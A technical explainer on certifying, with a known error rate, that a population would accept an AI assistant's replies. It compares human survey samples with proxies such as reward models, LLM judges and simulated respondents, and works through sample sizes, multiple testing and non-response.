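# Certifying that a population accepts AI outputs with rater models, simulated respondents and a small human sample

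## What an acceptance certificate claims, and what stands in for human raters

An acceptance certificate is a statement, with a known error rate, that at least a given share of a population would accept an AI system's outputs. The direct way to support one is to sample people from that population, show them outputs and count how many accept them. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers turn to cheaper substitutes, mostly models that predict how people would rate an output and language models that answer as if they were members of the public. Companies already sell the second kind. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the firms that market synthetic respondents or panels to supplement or replace human respondents. Whether such substitutes can support a claim about real people is mainly a statistical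 question, and much of the answer comes from survey sampling.

Suppose, as an example used throughout, that a developer runs an assistant that answers questions from the public in one country. The developer wants to state that at least 80% of the country's adults would accept the assistant's replies. It can afford about 300 human judgments, but automated ratings cost so little that it can collect as many as it likes.

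### The claim and its error rate

The population is all adults in the country, rather than the assistant's users or the people who sign up for online rating work. An output is a reply together with the request that prompted it. A rater is a member of the population who gives a judgment, which is a yes or no to one output. The acceptance rate of an output x, written p(x), is the share of the population that would accept x if asked. Average acceptance is p(x) averaged over the outputs the system produces, so common kinds of reply count for more than rare ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adult would accept one of these outputs, chosen at random. The threshold τ is the level that average acceptance is certified to reach, here 0.80.

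A certificate also needs an error rate, α. With α at 5%, a system whose true average acceptance is below 80% gets a certificate in at most 5% of repetitions of the whole exercise, each with fresh raters and fresh replies. This is a property of the procedure and does not mean that a particular certificate has a 95% chance of being true. The procedure is a hypothesis test. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats the certification of language models the same way, as a test of whether a model's true failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold, with a cap on the type I error. For acceptance, a type I error is certifying a system whose true acceptance is below the threshold. Refusing a certificate to a system that meets the threshold is a type II error, and α does not limit how often that happens. A small human sample hurts the developer mostly by making type II errors more likely, and a good proxy can help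 reduce them.

Many procedures base the certificate on an interval. Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the true value. If a developer computes a lower bound for average acceptance that lies below the true value with probability at least 95%, and issues the certificate only when the bound reaches 80%, then the error rate is at most 5%.

Whether the bound reaches 95% coverage at a given sample size depends on how it is derived. Most textbook intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent judgments is approximately normally distributed. The usual lower bound is the observed share minus 1.645 standard errors, and its coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. A finite-sample guarantee holds at the developer's actual sample size.

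The difference is easy to see in small samples. Suppose true acceptance is just under 80% and only ten people judge. The probability that all ten say yes is about 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. If they do, the estimated standard error is zero and the lower bound is 100%, so the developer issues a false certificate. This happens about twice as often as the stated 5%. With 300 judgments, the same formula requires at least 251 acceptances for a certificate, and a system at the 80% line reaches that number roughly 6% of the time. An exact binomial calculation requires 252 and keeps the error under 5%. So for a plain count of yeses from 300 independent judgments, the finite-sample guarantee needs one extra acceptance.

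A guarantee that holds at any sample size may be harder to obtain with a proxy, because a proxy-corrected estimate is no longer a count with a known distribution. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the framework that many later corrections extend. Its standard interval for an average reaches its stated coverage only in the limit, as the human sample and the pool of predictions both grow. A separate theorem gives intervals that are valid at any sample size, provided the simpler intervals used to build them are too.

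### Learned rater models

A proxy is any cheap stand-in for human ratings. A learned rater model is a proxy trained or prompted to predict how people would rate an output, and a developer of assistants probably already has one, a reward model. To build a reward model, developers ask people to compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The model assigns each reply a score r, and under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as likely as possible. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) observe in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* that most work on fitting language models to diverse groups still trains on such pairwise orderings.

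These scores are an awkward starting point for a certificate. Only the differences between them affect predictions, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The scores rank replies, but no point on the scale marks where 80% of adults would say yes. A reply can win every comparison even if most people would reject it. Tying the scale to acceptance requires some yes-or-no judgments from people.

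A language-model judge labels each reply directly, following the developer's written description of what counts as acceptable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats such a judge as a low-cost evaluator that marks each response as a failure or not, and pairs it with a much smaller set of labels from an expensive source such as a human expert. Two rates describe the judge's errors: how often it flags true failures, and how often it flags responses that are fine. Similar rates can describe a judge of acceptance. Suppose a judge says yes in 95% of the cases where a person would say yes, and in 40% of the cases where a person would say no. If people accept 75% of replies, the judge accepts 0.95 × 75% + 0.40 × 25%, or 81.25%. The system falls five points short of an 80% threshold, but the judge's acceptance rate is above it.

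A second difficulty, which would remain even with a much better judge, is that this kind of evaluation assumes each reply has one correct label, but people usually disagree. If 70% of adults would accept every reply the assistant gives, a judge that always predicts the majority view correctly will report 100% acceptance.

Models of individual annotators avoid this by predicting each person separately. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained one on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 annotators had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and each annotator had rated at least 20 comments. When the researchers collapsed the scale to toxic or not, annotators disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time. The model combines numerical representations of the text, the annotator and each group the annotator belongs to. The group representations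 make up for the few ratings each person gave, and the individual ones capture how a person differs from their groups. A user specifies a jury, for instance six men and six women. The program draws matching annotators, predicts each one's rating and takes the majority or the mean, then repeats this with many juries and returns the median result. Its predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on pooled labels.

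Our developer could fill the jury seats in proportion to the national census and get a predicted acceptance rate. That rate would still describe jurors drawn from the annotator pool, and people who label comments may differ from other adults of the same age, sex and education. Gordon and colleagues also point out that taking the median over juries protects against errors that affect a few jurors but much less against errors that affect most of them, which are the kind that move an average across a threshold.

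Models can also be trained to predict the share of a group that chooses each answer, rather than each individual's answer. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records, each showing how one group answered one question. The model takes the question and a description of the group, and outputs a probability for each answer option. The training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the predicted one. For a yes-or-no question where a share p of the group says yes and the model predicts q, the loss is p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero when q equals p and grows steeply when the model assigns a low probability to an answer that many people chose.

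Only this model gives its output directly in the units a certificate needs, since a weighted sum over groups gives a predicted p(x). Fine-tuning cut the distance between predicted and human distributions by 32 to 46% compared with the best earlier methods. On questions from a survey organisation absent from the training data, the best model scored 0.096, where 0 is a perfect match. Guessing all options equally scored 0.208, and a fresh draw from the human respondents scored 0.033. However, the training questions were about public affairs, so a developer would need similar records of how groups respond to an assistant's replies.

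### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model with instructions to answer as a person with a given profile. For the running case a prompt might read:

> You are a 58-year-old woman. You live in a small town, left school at 16 and work as a cook in a school canteen. You are married and have two grown children. A landlord asked an AI assistant whether he could keep the deposit of a tenant who moved out early. Would you accept the assistant's reply below? Answer only Yes or No.

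The developer draws profiles from a census or a survey, so that the mix of ages, regions and occupations matches the country's, and runs the prompt once or several times for each profile. The set of answers is called a silicon sample, and the share of yes answers in it estimates p(x).

The name comes from *Out of One, Many*, a 2022 paper by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. They had noticed that such a model has many different biases, each matching some part of the public, and that the right prompt could bring out a particular one. They wrote first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") from the records of real participants in American surveys and used these as prompts. Text from the internet over-represents some kinds of people, so a model's answers without a backstory reflect the wrong mix. The sampling step was meant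 to correct this. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then P(V) is the sum of P(V | B)·P(B) over all backstories. Argyle and colleagues took P(B) from a nationally representative survey and used the model only to estimate P(V | B).

This corrects only the mix of people. The paper says the method works as long as the model gets the conditional distribution right. In its test on three presidential elections, the average predicted probability of a Republican vote was 0.391 for 2012, 0.432 for 2016 and 0.472 for 2020, compared with survey figures of 0.404, 0.477 and 0.412. That is impressively close for exploring hypotheses before fielding a survey, which is the use the paper recommends, and the simulation for one of its studies cost $29. It is less reassuring for a certificate, because the 2020 error was six points, the difference between a system at 83% and one at 77%, and the model overestimated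 the Republican vote that year after underestimating it in the previous two elections.

Another early paper, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), simulated different participants by changing only the surname and title in the prompt. Prompts have since grown longer. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) described each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents to GPT-5.4 using 14 variables, including home language, religion, occupation and parents' education, and simulated each person 30 times. A full set of answers from one simulated respondent cost about one cent when the questions went to the model in small blocks, each in a fresh session, and half a cent when they all went in one prompt. The single prompt matched the human means slightly better, but the simulated opinions varied less than the real ones under both methods.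 Some researchers replace the profile with a person's earlier survey answers or an interview transcript to build a "digital twin".

The builder must choose which model to use, how much randomness to allow in its answers, which traits to mention, and whether to ask questions one at a time or all together. Cummins reran one of Argyle and colleagues' studies under 66 defensible combinations of such choices, and the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from .23 to .84. Two developers with the same assistant and the same census could therefore make reasonable choices and still produce quite different silicon samples.

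### Replacing human ratings or supplementing them

A developer can use any of these proxies to replace human ratings or to supplement them. Replacing them, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the imputation approach, means treating the proxy's verdicts as if people had given them. Supplementing them means using a human sample to measure the proxy's error and correct for it. Only the second approach can give a guarantee about people without assuming that the proxy is accurate.

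In two imaginary countries, the proxy gives each reply the same rating, but adults accept 82% of replies in the first country and 72% in the second. A procedure that uses only proxy ratings has the same data in both, so it issues certificates equally often. If it certifies the system nine times in ten in the first country, where the system deserves it, it also does so nine times in ten in the second, where the system does not. Adding ten million simulated respondents would not help, because they would make the estimate of the proxy's average more precise without showing how far that average is from the human one. With proxy ratings alone, ruling out the second country requires an assumption about the proxy.

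People who use proxies as replacements usually support that assumption with earlier comparisons in which the proxy and a human sample agreed. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this practice "validate-then-simulate" and classify it as heuristic. Drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and co-authors, they set out two conditions it must meet to give valid estimates. The model's training data must not contain the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise, and replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change the population averages that define the quantity of interest. For average acceptance, the second condition means that the proxy's errors must cancel out exactly. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident of that would not need the simulation. High accuracy on individual cases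 does not guarantee valid estimates either. They cite a simulation by Egami and co-authors in which labels that were 90% accurate were used in a regression without correction, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Testing the proxy on 300 human judgments leaves uncertainty about its average error, often of several percentage points, so the developer can't then safely rely on the proxy alone. If the developer ignores that uncertainty, the certificate again rests on an assumption. Including the measured error and its uncertainty in the lower bound uses the human sample to correct the proxy, which is the supplementing approach.

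Supplementing human ratings with proxy ratings requires two sets of cases. In the labelled sample, of size n, every case has both a human rating and a proxy rating. The unlabelled pool, of size N, is larger, comes from the same distribution and has only proxy ratings. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the proxy's average on the pool and shifts it by the average difference between human and proxy ratings in the labelled sample. If the proxy rates ten points too high on average, it does so in both sets, apart from sampling error, and the shift removes this bias. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) say that validity comes from the human responses and that the predictions can only add precision. Predictions that are too high or too low on average can still be useful if they rise and fall with the real answers.

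The guarantee depends on conditions other than the proxy's accuracy. The labelled sample and the pool must represent the same population and the same stream of outputs, or be weighted so that they do. Judgments from 300 volunteers on a rating website, for example, correct the proxy towards the views of such volunteers, which may differ from those of the target population. The proxy must also be independent of the data used to correct it. A developer who tries 66 prompts on the 300 judgments, keeps the prompt that agrees best and then uses the same judgments to measure the proxy's error will tend to underestimate that error. Hullman and colleagues also caution that a human sample large enough to estimate the proxy's error reliably may be large enough to answer the question without the proxy.

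## Stating the claim and costing it with human raters alone

Without any proxy, the number of human judgments a certificate needs depends on what the developer wants to claim. "At least 80% of adults would accept the assistant's replies" could mean several things, which take anywhere from a few dozen judgments to tens of thousands to certify.

### Four claims

In the table below, X is a randomly drawn system output, s is a required share of outputs, and p_g(x) is the acceptance rate of output x within group g.

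| Claim | Formula | What varies at random | When a certificate is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output reaches τ | p(x) ≥ τ | Raters | This output's acceptance rate is below τ |
| Average acceptance reaches τ | E[p(X)] ≥ τ | Outputs and raters | The average over all the system's outputs is below τ |
| A stated share of outputs each reach τ | P[p(X) ≥ τ] ≥ s | Outputs, and the raters of each | Fewer than a share s of outputs reach τ |
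| Every named group reaches τ | E[p_g(X)] ≥ τ for every g | Outputs, and raters within each group | At least one group's average is below τ |

The probability that α limits runs over whatever the third column lists. For a single output, the text stays the same and only the sample of raters changes from one repetition to the next. For average acceptance, the simplest design shows each randomly chosen adult a different randomly chosen reply. Each judgment is then a yes with probability equal to average acceptance, and the count of yeses is exactly binomial. (Judgments are no longer independent if the same people rate many replies; *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that on one dataset the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked raters across items.)

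A developer who picks 300 replies once and samples only the raters can certify the average over those 300 replies, but not over the replies the assistant will give next week. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST (February 2026), similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include variation from the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

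### A system that passes only on average

Suppose the assistant gives three kinds of reply, replies of the same kind all have the same acceptance rate, and a quarter of adults are 65 or over. The figures are invented.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Accepted by adults under 65 | Accepted by adults 65 and over | Accepted by all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forms, fees and opening hours | 60% | 96% | 84% | 93% |
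| Health | 20% | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Legal disputes | 20% | 72% | 56% | 68% |
| Average over replies | | 88% | 73.6% | 84.4% |

At τ = 0.80, the claim about average acceptance is true. A claim that 90% of replies each reach 80% acceptance is false, because only the replies about forms do, and they make up 60% of the total. The claim that both age groups reach 80% is also false, since older adults accept 73.6%.

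An average acceptance rate of m guarantees only that a share (m − τ)/(1 − τ) of outputs reach the threshold τ. Here that share is 0.044/0.20, or 22%, because in the worst case 22% of replies are accepted by everyone and the rest fall just under the threshold. A high share of outputs reaching τ doesn't guarantee a high average either. If 90% of replies have an acceptance rate of exactly 80% and nobody accepts the others, the average is 72%. If the named groups cover the whole population, the group claim does imply the average claim, because the overall average is a weighted mean of the group averages.

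The developer also cannot estimate the share from data collected for the average. When one adult judges each reply, the judgments of the system in the table are independent, and each has an 84.4% probability of being a yes. The same would be true of a system whose every reply had an acceptance rate of 84.4%, and that system would fully meet the share claim. Distinguishing the two systems requires several judgments of the same reply.

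### The unanimity rule

The smallest human sample that can certify a single output is one in which everybody accepts it. If p(x) is below τ, the probability that n independent raters all say yes is p(x)ⁿ, which is less than τⁿ. A developer who certifies only on a unanimous yes therefore keeps the error rate at or below α whenever

τⁿ ≤ α, or equivalently n ≥ ln α / ln τ.

With α at 5%, this means 14 out of 14 raters must accept for τ = 0.80, 29 out of 29 for 0.90, 59 out of 59 for 0.95 and 299 out of 299 for 0.99. When τ is close to 1, the number of raters needed is roughly 3/(1 − τ), so halving the tolerated share of rejections doubles it. Quality engineers have long used the same rule for batches of parts. Jose (2023) calls it the success run theorem and gives the same 59 out of 59. Very strict thresholds require large samples. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text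 Screening* (2026) calculates that it takes 2,995 human-written documents without one false alert to show that a detector of AI-written text has a false-alert rate below 0.1%.

The rule needs few raters but rejects most good outputs. At τ = 0.90, an output that 95% of adults would accept gets 29 yeses out of 29 only 23% of the time. An output would need a true acceptance rate of 99.2% to pass 80% of the time.

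### Allowing some rejections

The developer can tolerate e rejections among n raters if that few would be unlikely for an output right at the threshold:

Σ (from i = 0 to e) C(n, i) · (1 − τ)ⁱ · τⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α.

Setting e to zero gives the unanimity rule again. At τ = 0.90, allowing one rejection raises the required sample from 29 to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61.

The rule is equivalent to computing the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, the standard exact confidence bound for a binomial proportion, and checking that it reaches τ. With k acceptances, the bound is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, or zero if k is zero. *RubricWorld* (2026) notes that the beta distribution is only a calculation tool and involves no prior belief about the answer. The guarantee holds at any sample size, whereas existing guidance for AI evaluation relies on normal approximations,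 as Arawjo observes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

With τ = 0.90, an output that 11 of 179 raters reject passes, with a lower bound just over 90%. If its true acceptance rate were 90%, about 18 rejections would be typical, and 11 or fewer would occur with probability 4.9%. Twelve or fewer would occur with probability 8.4%, so a twelfth rejection would make the output fail. The sample size comes from *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies systems that answer only when they appear reliable enough and applies the same rule to their errors. The paper defines availability as how often a system that deserves a certificate will get one. For a true rate of 95% and a threshold of 90%, it gives 179 as the sample size for an 80% chance of passing. That is about six times as many raters as the unanimity rule requires, and it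 raises the chance of passing from 23% to 81%.

By the same arithmetic, the developer in the running case needs 252 acceptances from 300 judgments when τ = 0.80. The system in the invented table, with a true average of 84.4%, reaches that number about 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% with human raters alone would take roughly 500 judgments. A proxy is worth having here if it keeps the error rate at 5% and either raises the 60% chance without more human ratings or reaches 80% with clearly fewer than 500.

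### Many claims at once

Testing each output at a 5% error rate can produce many false certificates when there are many outputs. If 1,000 replies all had acceptance rates just under 90% and 29 people judged each one, about 47 replies would be accepted unanimously and falsely certified. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, defines the familywise error rate as the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni method keeps this rate at or below α by testing each claim at α divided by the number of claims. It works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. With 1,000 claims and an α of 5%, each claim is tested at 0.005%, and these error rates sum to 5%.

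For 1,000 outputs at τ = 0.90, each unanimity test must therefore satisfy 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.00005, so n = 94. The total is 94,000 judgments, compared with 29,000 at the unadjusted level. Hemerik's proof holds however the tests depend on one another, so the same 94 adults could judge every output, as long as they are an independent random sample of the population. If the tests were independent, a slightly larger error rate per test would be valid, but each output would still need 94 raters. Holm's method relaxes Bonferroni's requirement as outputs pass. Once it has certified 500 of the 1,000, it divides α by the remaining 500, and 88 unanimous raters are enough for the next output.

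All 94 people would accept an output with a true acceptance rate of 95% less than 1% of the time. Priye and colleagues give more realistic figures. If α is divided equally among the claims, the true rate and threshold stay the same, and each claim has an 80% chance of passing, the sample needed per claim grows from 179 for one claim to 287 for five, 450 for 50 and 600 for 500. The distance between the true rate and the threshold matters far more. With 50 claims, lowering the true rate from 95% to 91% raises the sample from 450 to 13,407 per claim.

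The developer can test the claim that every named group reaches τ without dividing α among the groups' tests. It issues one certificate, and only if every group's test passes. If some group is really below τ, a false certificate requires that group's own test to pass, which happens with probability at most α. *Familial inference* (2022) credits the proof to Berger in 1982 and notes that the actual error rate is generally lower. For example, if two groups with separate samples are both just below τ, both tests pass at most 0.25% of the time. The developer must divide α if it plans to publish a separate certificate for each group that passes.

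The group claim instead raises the developer's risk of missing a certificate when the claim is true. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, describes the same problem for drugs that must succeed on two outcomes: if each independent test has an 80% chance of success, both succeed 64% of the time. Suppose the assistant's true average is 88% in both age groups. Using all 300 judgments to test the overall average produces a certificate about 98% of the time. With 150 judgments per group, each test has an 81% chance of passing, and both pass about 66% of the time.

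Some statisticians would recover the loss by raising each test's α. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions this option, but the FDA calls it unacceptable. The FDA is right in the case of a certificate, because if one group is just under the threshold and all the others are far above it, the joint error rate is nearly that of the one group's test. Testing each group at 7% would then produce false certificates up to 7% of the time.

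### Choosing a claim, and fixing it

A claim about a single output makes sense for text that many people will see unchanged, such as a standard refusal or a safety warning. Most of the assistant's replies are new each time, so a certificate for one of them may cover text that never appears again.

Average acceptance is the cheapest claim about the system as a whole and is easy to explain, but high acceptance of common, easy replies can hide low acceptance of rare, important ones. The FDA gives a similar warning about combining outcomes such as heart attack, stroke and death into one measure, because the combined result can look favourable even if the drug makes the most serious outcome worse. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts rating AI replies on mental health disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. The study had only three raters, all experts,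 so it is weak evidence about the public, but if the pattern is general, an average hides disagreement about the replies that matter most.

The share claim limits how many replies may fall short, but it treats a reply that 79% of adults would accept the same as one that nobody would accept, and it requires repeated judgments of each sampled reply. The group claim addresses a concern that Priye and colleagues raise about patient subgroups, that a system can be safe on average and unsafe for some of the people it serves. It protects only the groups that the developer names, and it averages over replies within each group, so older adults' average acceptance could reach 80% even if they rejected most of the health advice. With 300 judgments, the developer can realistically aim for the average claim, or for a group claim covering two large groups if acceptance in both is well above the threshold.

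The developer must choose the claim before collecting ratings. A developer who tests the average, each age group and each kind of reply, then publishes whatever passes, has several chances to be wrong. The FDA calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 2.5% error rate, produce at least one false success about 22% of the time. Choosing among outputs creates the same problem, so a developer who collects ratings on 1,000 replies and certifies the best 20 must still divide α by 1,000.

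The written plan should therefore name the output or stream of outputs, the population and any groups, τ, α, the sample size and the number of rejections allowed. The sample size is easy to overlook, but without it a developer could keep recruiting until 29 raters in a row accept. This would eventually certify any output with some chance of acceptance, and at a true acceptance rate of 85% it would take about 740 raters on average. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that an audit whose stopping point depends on the results needs a sequential method, designed to stay valid however often the developer looks at the data.

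## Drawing a human sample that represents the population

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that each rater is an independent random draw from all the country's adults. In practice the raters are people the developer could reach and who agreed to answer, and a proxy cannot make up for the difference. Suppose 3% of adults answer surveys and would accept 84% of replies, while everyone else would accept 76%. Average acceptance is then just over 76%. If the 300 human judgments come from people who answer surveys, prediction-powered inference gives an estimate near 84%, however good the proxy, because the correction comes from those people. (A pool of invented personas may be unrepresentative too.)

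### Where the raters come from

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. This requires a sampling frame, a list that covers nearly everyone. American pollsters often use the postal service's list of home addresses. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a survey of this kind, with four and a half months of fieldwork. People first received mailed invitations to an online questionnaire. Those who did not respond later received a paper version, and anyone invited could phone an interviewer instead. Of the 5,511 respondents, 2,473 answered online, 2,694 on paper and 344 by phone, so an online-only survey might have missed more than half of them. That could make a certificate about an AI assistant inaccurate, since people who would rather use paper may also judge such software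 differently.

A probability-based panel is quicker. Its organisers recruit members through a random sample of addresses, then survey them online repeatedly. Members of an opt-in panel sign up through advertisements or reward schemes. Crowdworkers, who do paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), are also an opt-in sample. Nobody knows the chance that a given adult will end up in such a sample, and for many adults it is zero. AAPOR, the pollsters' professional association, calls it misleading to report a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample (Langer, 2026).

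The most useful comparison is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples of about 5,000 people each, and compared the weighted answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. On the 25 benchmarks available for subgroups, the opt-in error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, while the error for the probability-based panels was 3.6 for both groups. The assistant in the invented table has a true average of 84.4%, which is 4.4 points above its threshold, a smaller margin than the average opt-in error.

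Some of this error came from people who say yes to everything. On the opt-in samples, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2% on the probability-based panels. This habit particularly affects acceptance questions. If a share ε of raters always say yes, a system with a true acceptance rate of τ appears to have a rate of ε + (1 − ε)τ. When ε is 8%, a true rate of 80% appears to be 81.6%. The developer could ask a random half of the raters whether they would reject the reply. People who always say yes would then count as accepting only half the time, which lowers the estimate and makes a false certificate less likely, provided that honest raters treat the two questions as opposites.

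Screening out bogus respondents helps, though it can expose other errors. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* asked 11,114 opt-in respondents about four things that almost nobody has done. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four. Removing this 18% cut the share who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%. It also moved the sample's 2024 presidential vote from a tie to a three-point lead for Kamala Harris, who lost the election. The bogus respondents had leaned towards Donald Trump, which had hidden the sample's shortage of his real supporters.

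Survey firms disagree about how much the type of sample matters. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, object that the opt-in samples in Pew's 2021 comparison used simple quotas, and that two of them drew on marketplaces that pool respondents from many sources. They put response rates for the most rigorous probability samples at about 1.6 to 3.4%, and report that all 81 such samples in their review of late 2020 election polls overestimated Joe Biden's vote. Their employer, Verasight, sells both kinds of sample. Bilgen and Dutwin (2026), in *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be a Dangerous Gamble*, argue for probability sampling, and their employer, NORC, sells a probability-based panel. Enns and Marshall are right that random selection no longer guarantees a representative sample. This weakens the case for probability panels,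 but it doesn't show that a particular opt-in panel is accurate enough for a four-point margin. The developer should therefore use a probability-based panel if it can afford one.

### Non-response and weighting

When most invited people do not respond, the data cannot show how they would have answered. Let a be the acceptance rate among people who would respond, and c the share of the population who would. Average acceptance lies between a·c, if everyone else would reject, and a·c + (1 − c), if everyone else would accept. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, point out that the width of this interval is the non-response rate and that a larger sample does not narrow it. They apply this to a New York Times/Siena poll with a response rate of about 1.4% and a stated margin of error of 2.8 points. Their formula gives a margin of about 49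 points if nothing is assumed about the people who did not respond.

The lower end of the interval can never exceed c. To certify 80% acceptance without assuming anything about non-respondents, the developer would therefore need a response rate of at least 80%, even if every respondent accepted. No ordinary survey has a response rate near that level, so every certificate about the general public depends on some assumption about people who did not answer.

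Weighting is the usual way to correct a sample whose group proportions differ from the population's. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the invented table, people aged 65 and over make up a quarter of adults and accept 73.6% of replies, compared with 88% for younger adults. If only 30 of the 300 raters are 65 or over, the expected unweighted average is 86.6%. Giving each older rater a weight of 2.5 and each younger one 0.83 lowers it to the true 84.4%.

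Weighting by age works only if, within each age group, people who answer would accept replies at the same rate as people who don't. If the older respondents are mostly keen AI users and accept 92% of replies, the unweighted average is 88.4% and the weighted average is 89%. Weighting then increases the error because it gives more influence to older raters who are unlike other older people. Enns and Marshall describe the same effect in a political survey weighted by education.

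Matching on more characteristics does not necessarily solve the problem. The 2024 Cooperative Election Study chose 60,000 Americans from the polling firm YouGov's pool, matching each one to a person drawn at random from the adult population. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, compared the sample with the election result, using an identity from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng:

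error = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and holding the opinion, f is the sample's share of the population, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion. For Trump votes, ρ averaged −0.0044 across states. Even a correlation this small produces an error of about 11 percentage points in Texas, where 4,222 respondents represented 11.4 million voters. Chooi calculates that the state samples, which ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, were each only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22.

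These figures overstate the effect of non-response alone, since they include respondents who did not vote. Among confirmed voters, the average correlation was −0.0030. The study's final weights largely removed the bias, but they used the election result. Developers have no such result, because nobody will count how many adults accept the assistant's replies.

Weighting also reduces precision. A common approximation for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. In the age example it comes to 240, so the 300 weighted judgments are about as precise as 240 unweighted ones. The exact rule of 252 acceptances from 300 also no longer applies, because a weighted average is not a simple count. The guarantee becomes approximate, and it holds only if respondents resemble non-respondents within each weighting group.

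The developer should state that condition in the certificate, along with how far it could be violated before the claim became false. With a 3% response rate and 84% acceptance among respondents, acceptance in the population reaches 80% as long as at least 79.9% of non-respondents accept, ignoring sampling error. The claim therefore holds if acceptance is up to about four points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. A developer who does not want to rely on this condition could instead certify acceptance among the members of a named panel. That requires no assumption about people outside the panel if the developer selects members at random and nearly all of them answer, but the result is of less interest to the public.

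### Several judgments from one rater

Once a person has agreed to take part, asking for more judgments costs little, so developers are tempted to use a few raters heavily. But lenient people tend to accept most of what they see and strict people tend to reject it. Let r be the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgments by different people, and 1 if each rater always gives the same answer. When every rater gives m judgments, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent judgments by a factor called the design effect:

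design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If 20 raters judge 50 outputs each and the correlation between judgments by the same rater is r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8, so the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to about 93 independent ones.

| Raters | Outputs per rater | Judgments | Design effect at r = 0.2 | Effective sample size |
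|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 10.8 | 93 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 2 | 300 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 |

Two hundred people who each judge one randomly assigned output provide more than twice as much information as the 20 heavy raters, from a fifth as many judgments. Collecting more judgments from the same 20 would hardly help, because at r = 0.2 they can never provide more information than 20/0.2 = 100 independent judgments.

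Ignoring the correlation makes false certificates much more common. If the developer treats the 1,000 judgments as independent, the calculated standard error is 1.3 points, when the real one is about 4.2. A system just under the 80% line then passes the usual 5% test roughly 31% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The figure of 93 counts only the clustering by rater, which is all there is if the 20 people judge 1,000 different outputs between them. If they all judge the same 50 outputs, judgments of the same output also resemble one another, because some replies are easier to accept than others. Let s be the correlation between two people's judgments of one output. With R raters who each judge the same K outputs, a simple model that treats the two sources of variation as separate gives

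1/(effective sample size) = r/R + s/K + (1 − r − s)/(RK).

The acceptance rates in the invented table imply that s is about 0.09. The 1,000 judgments are then worth about 80 independent ones.

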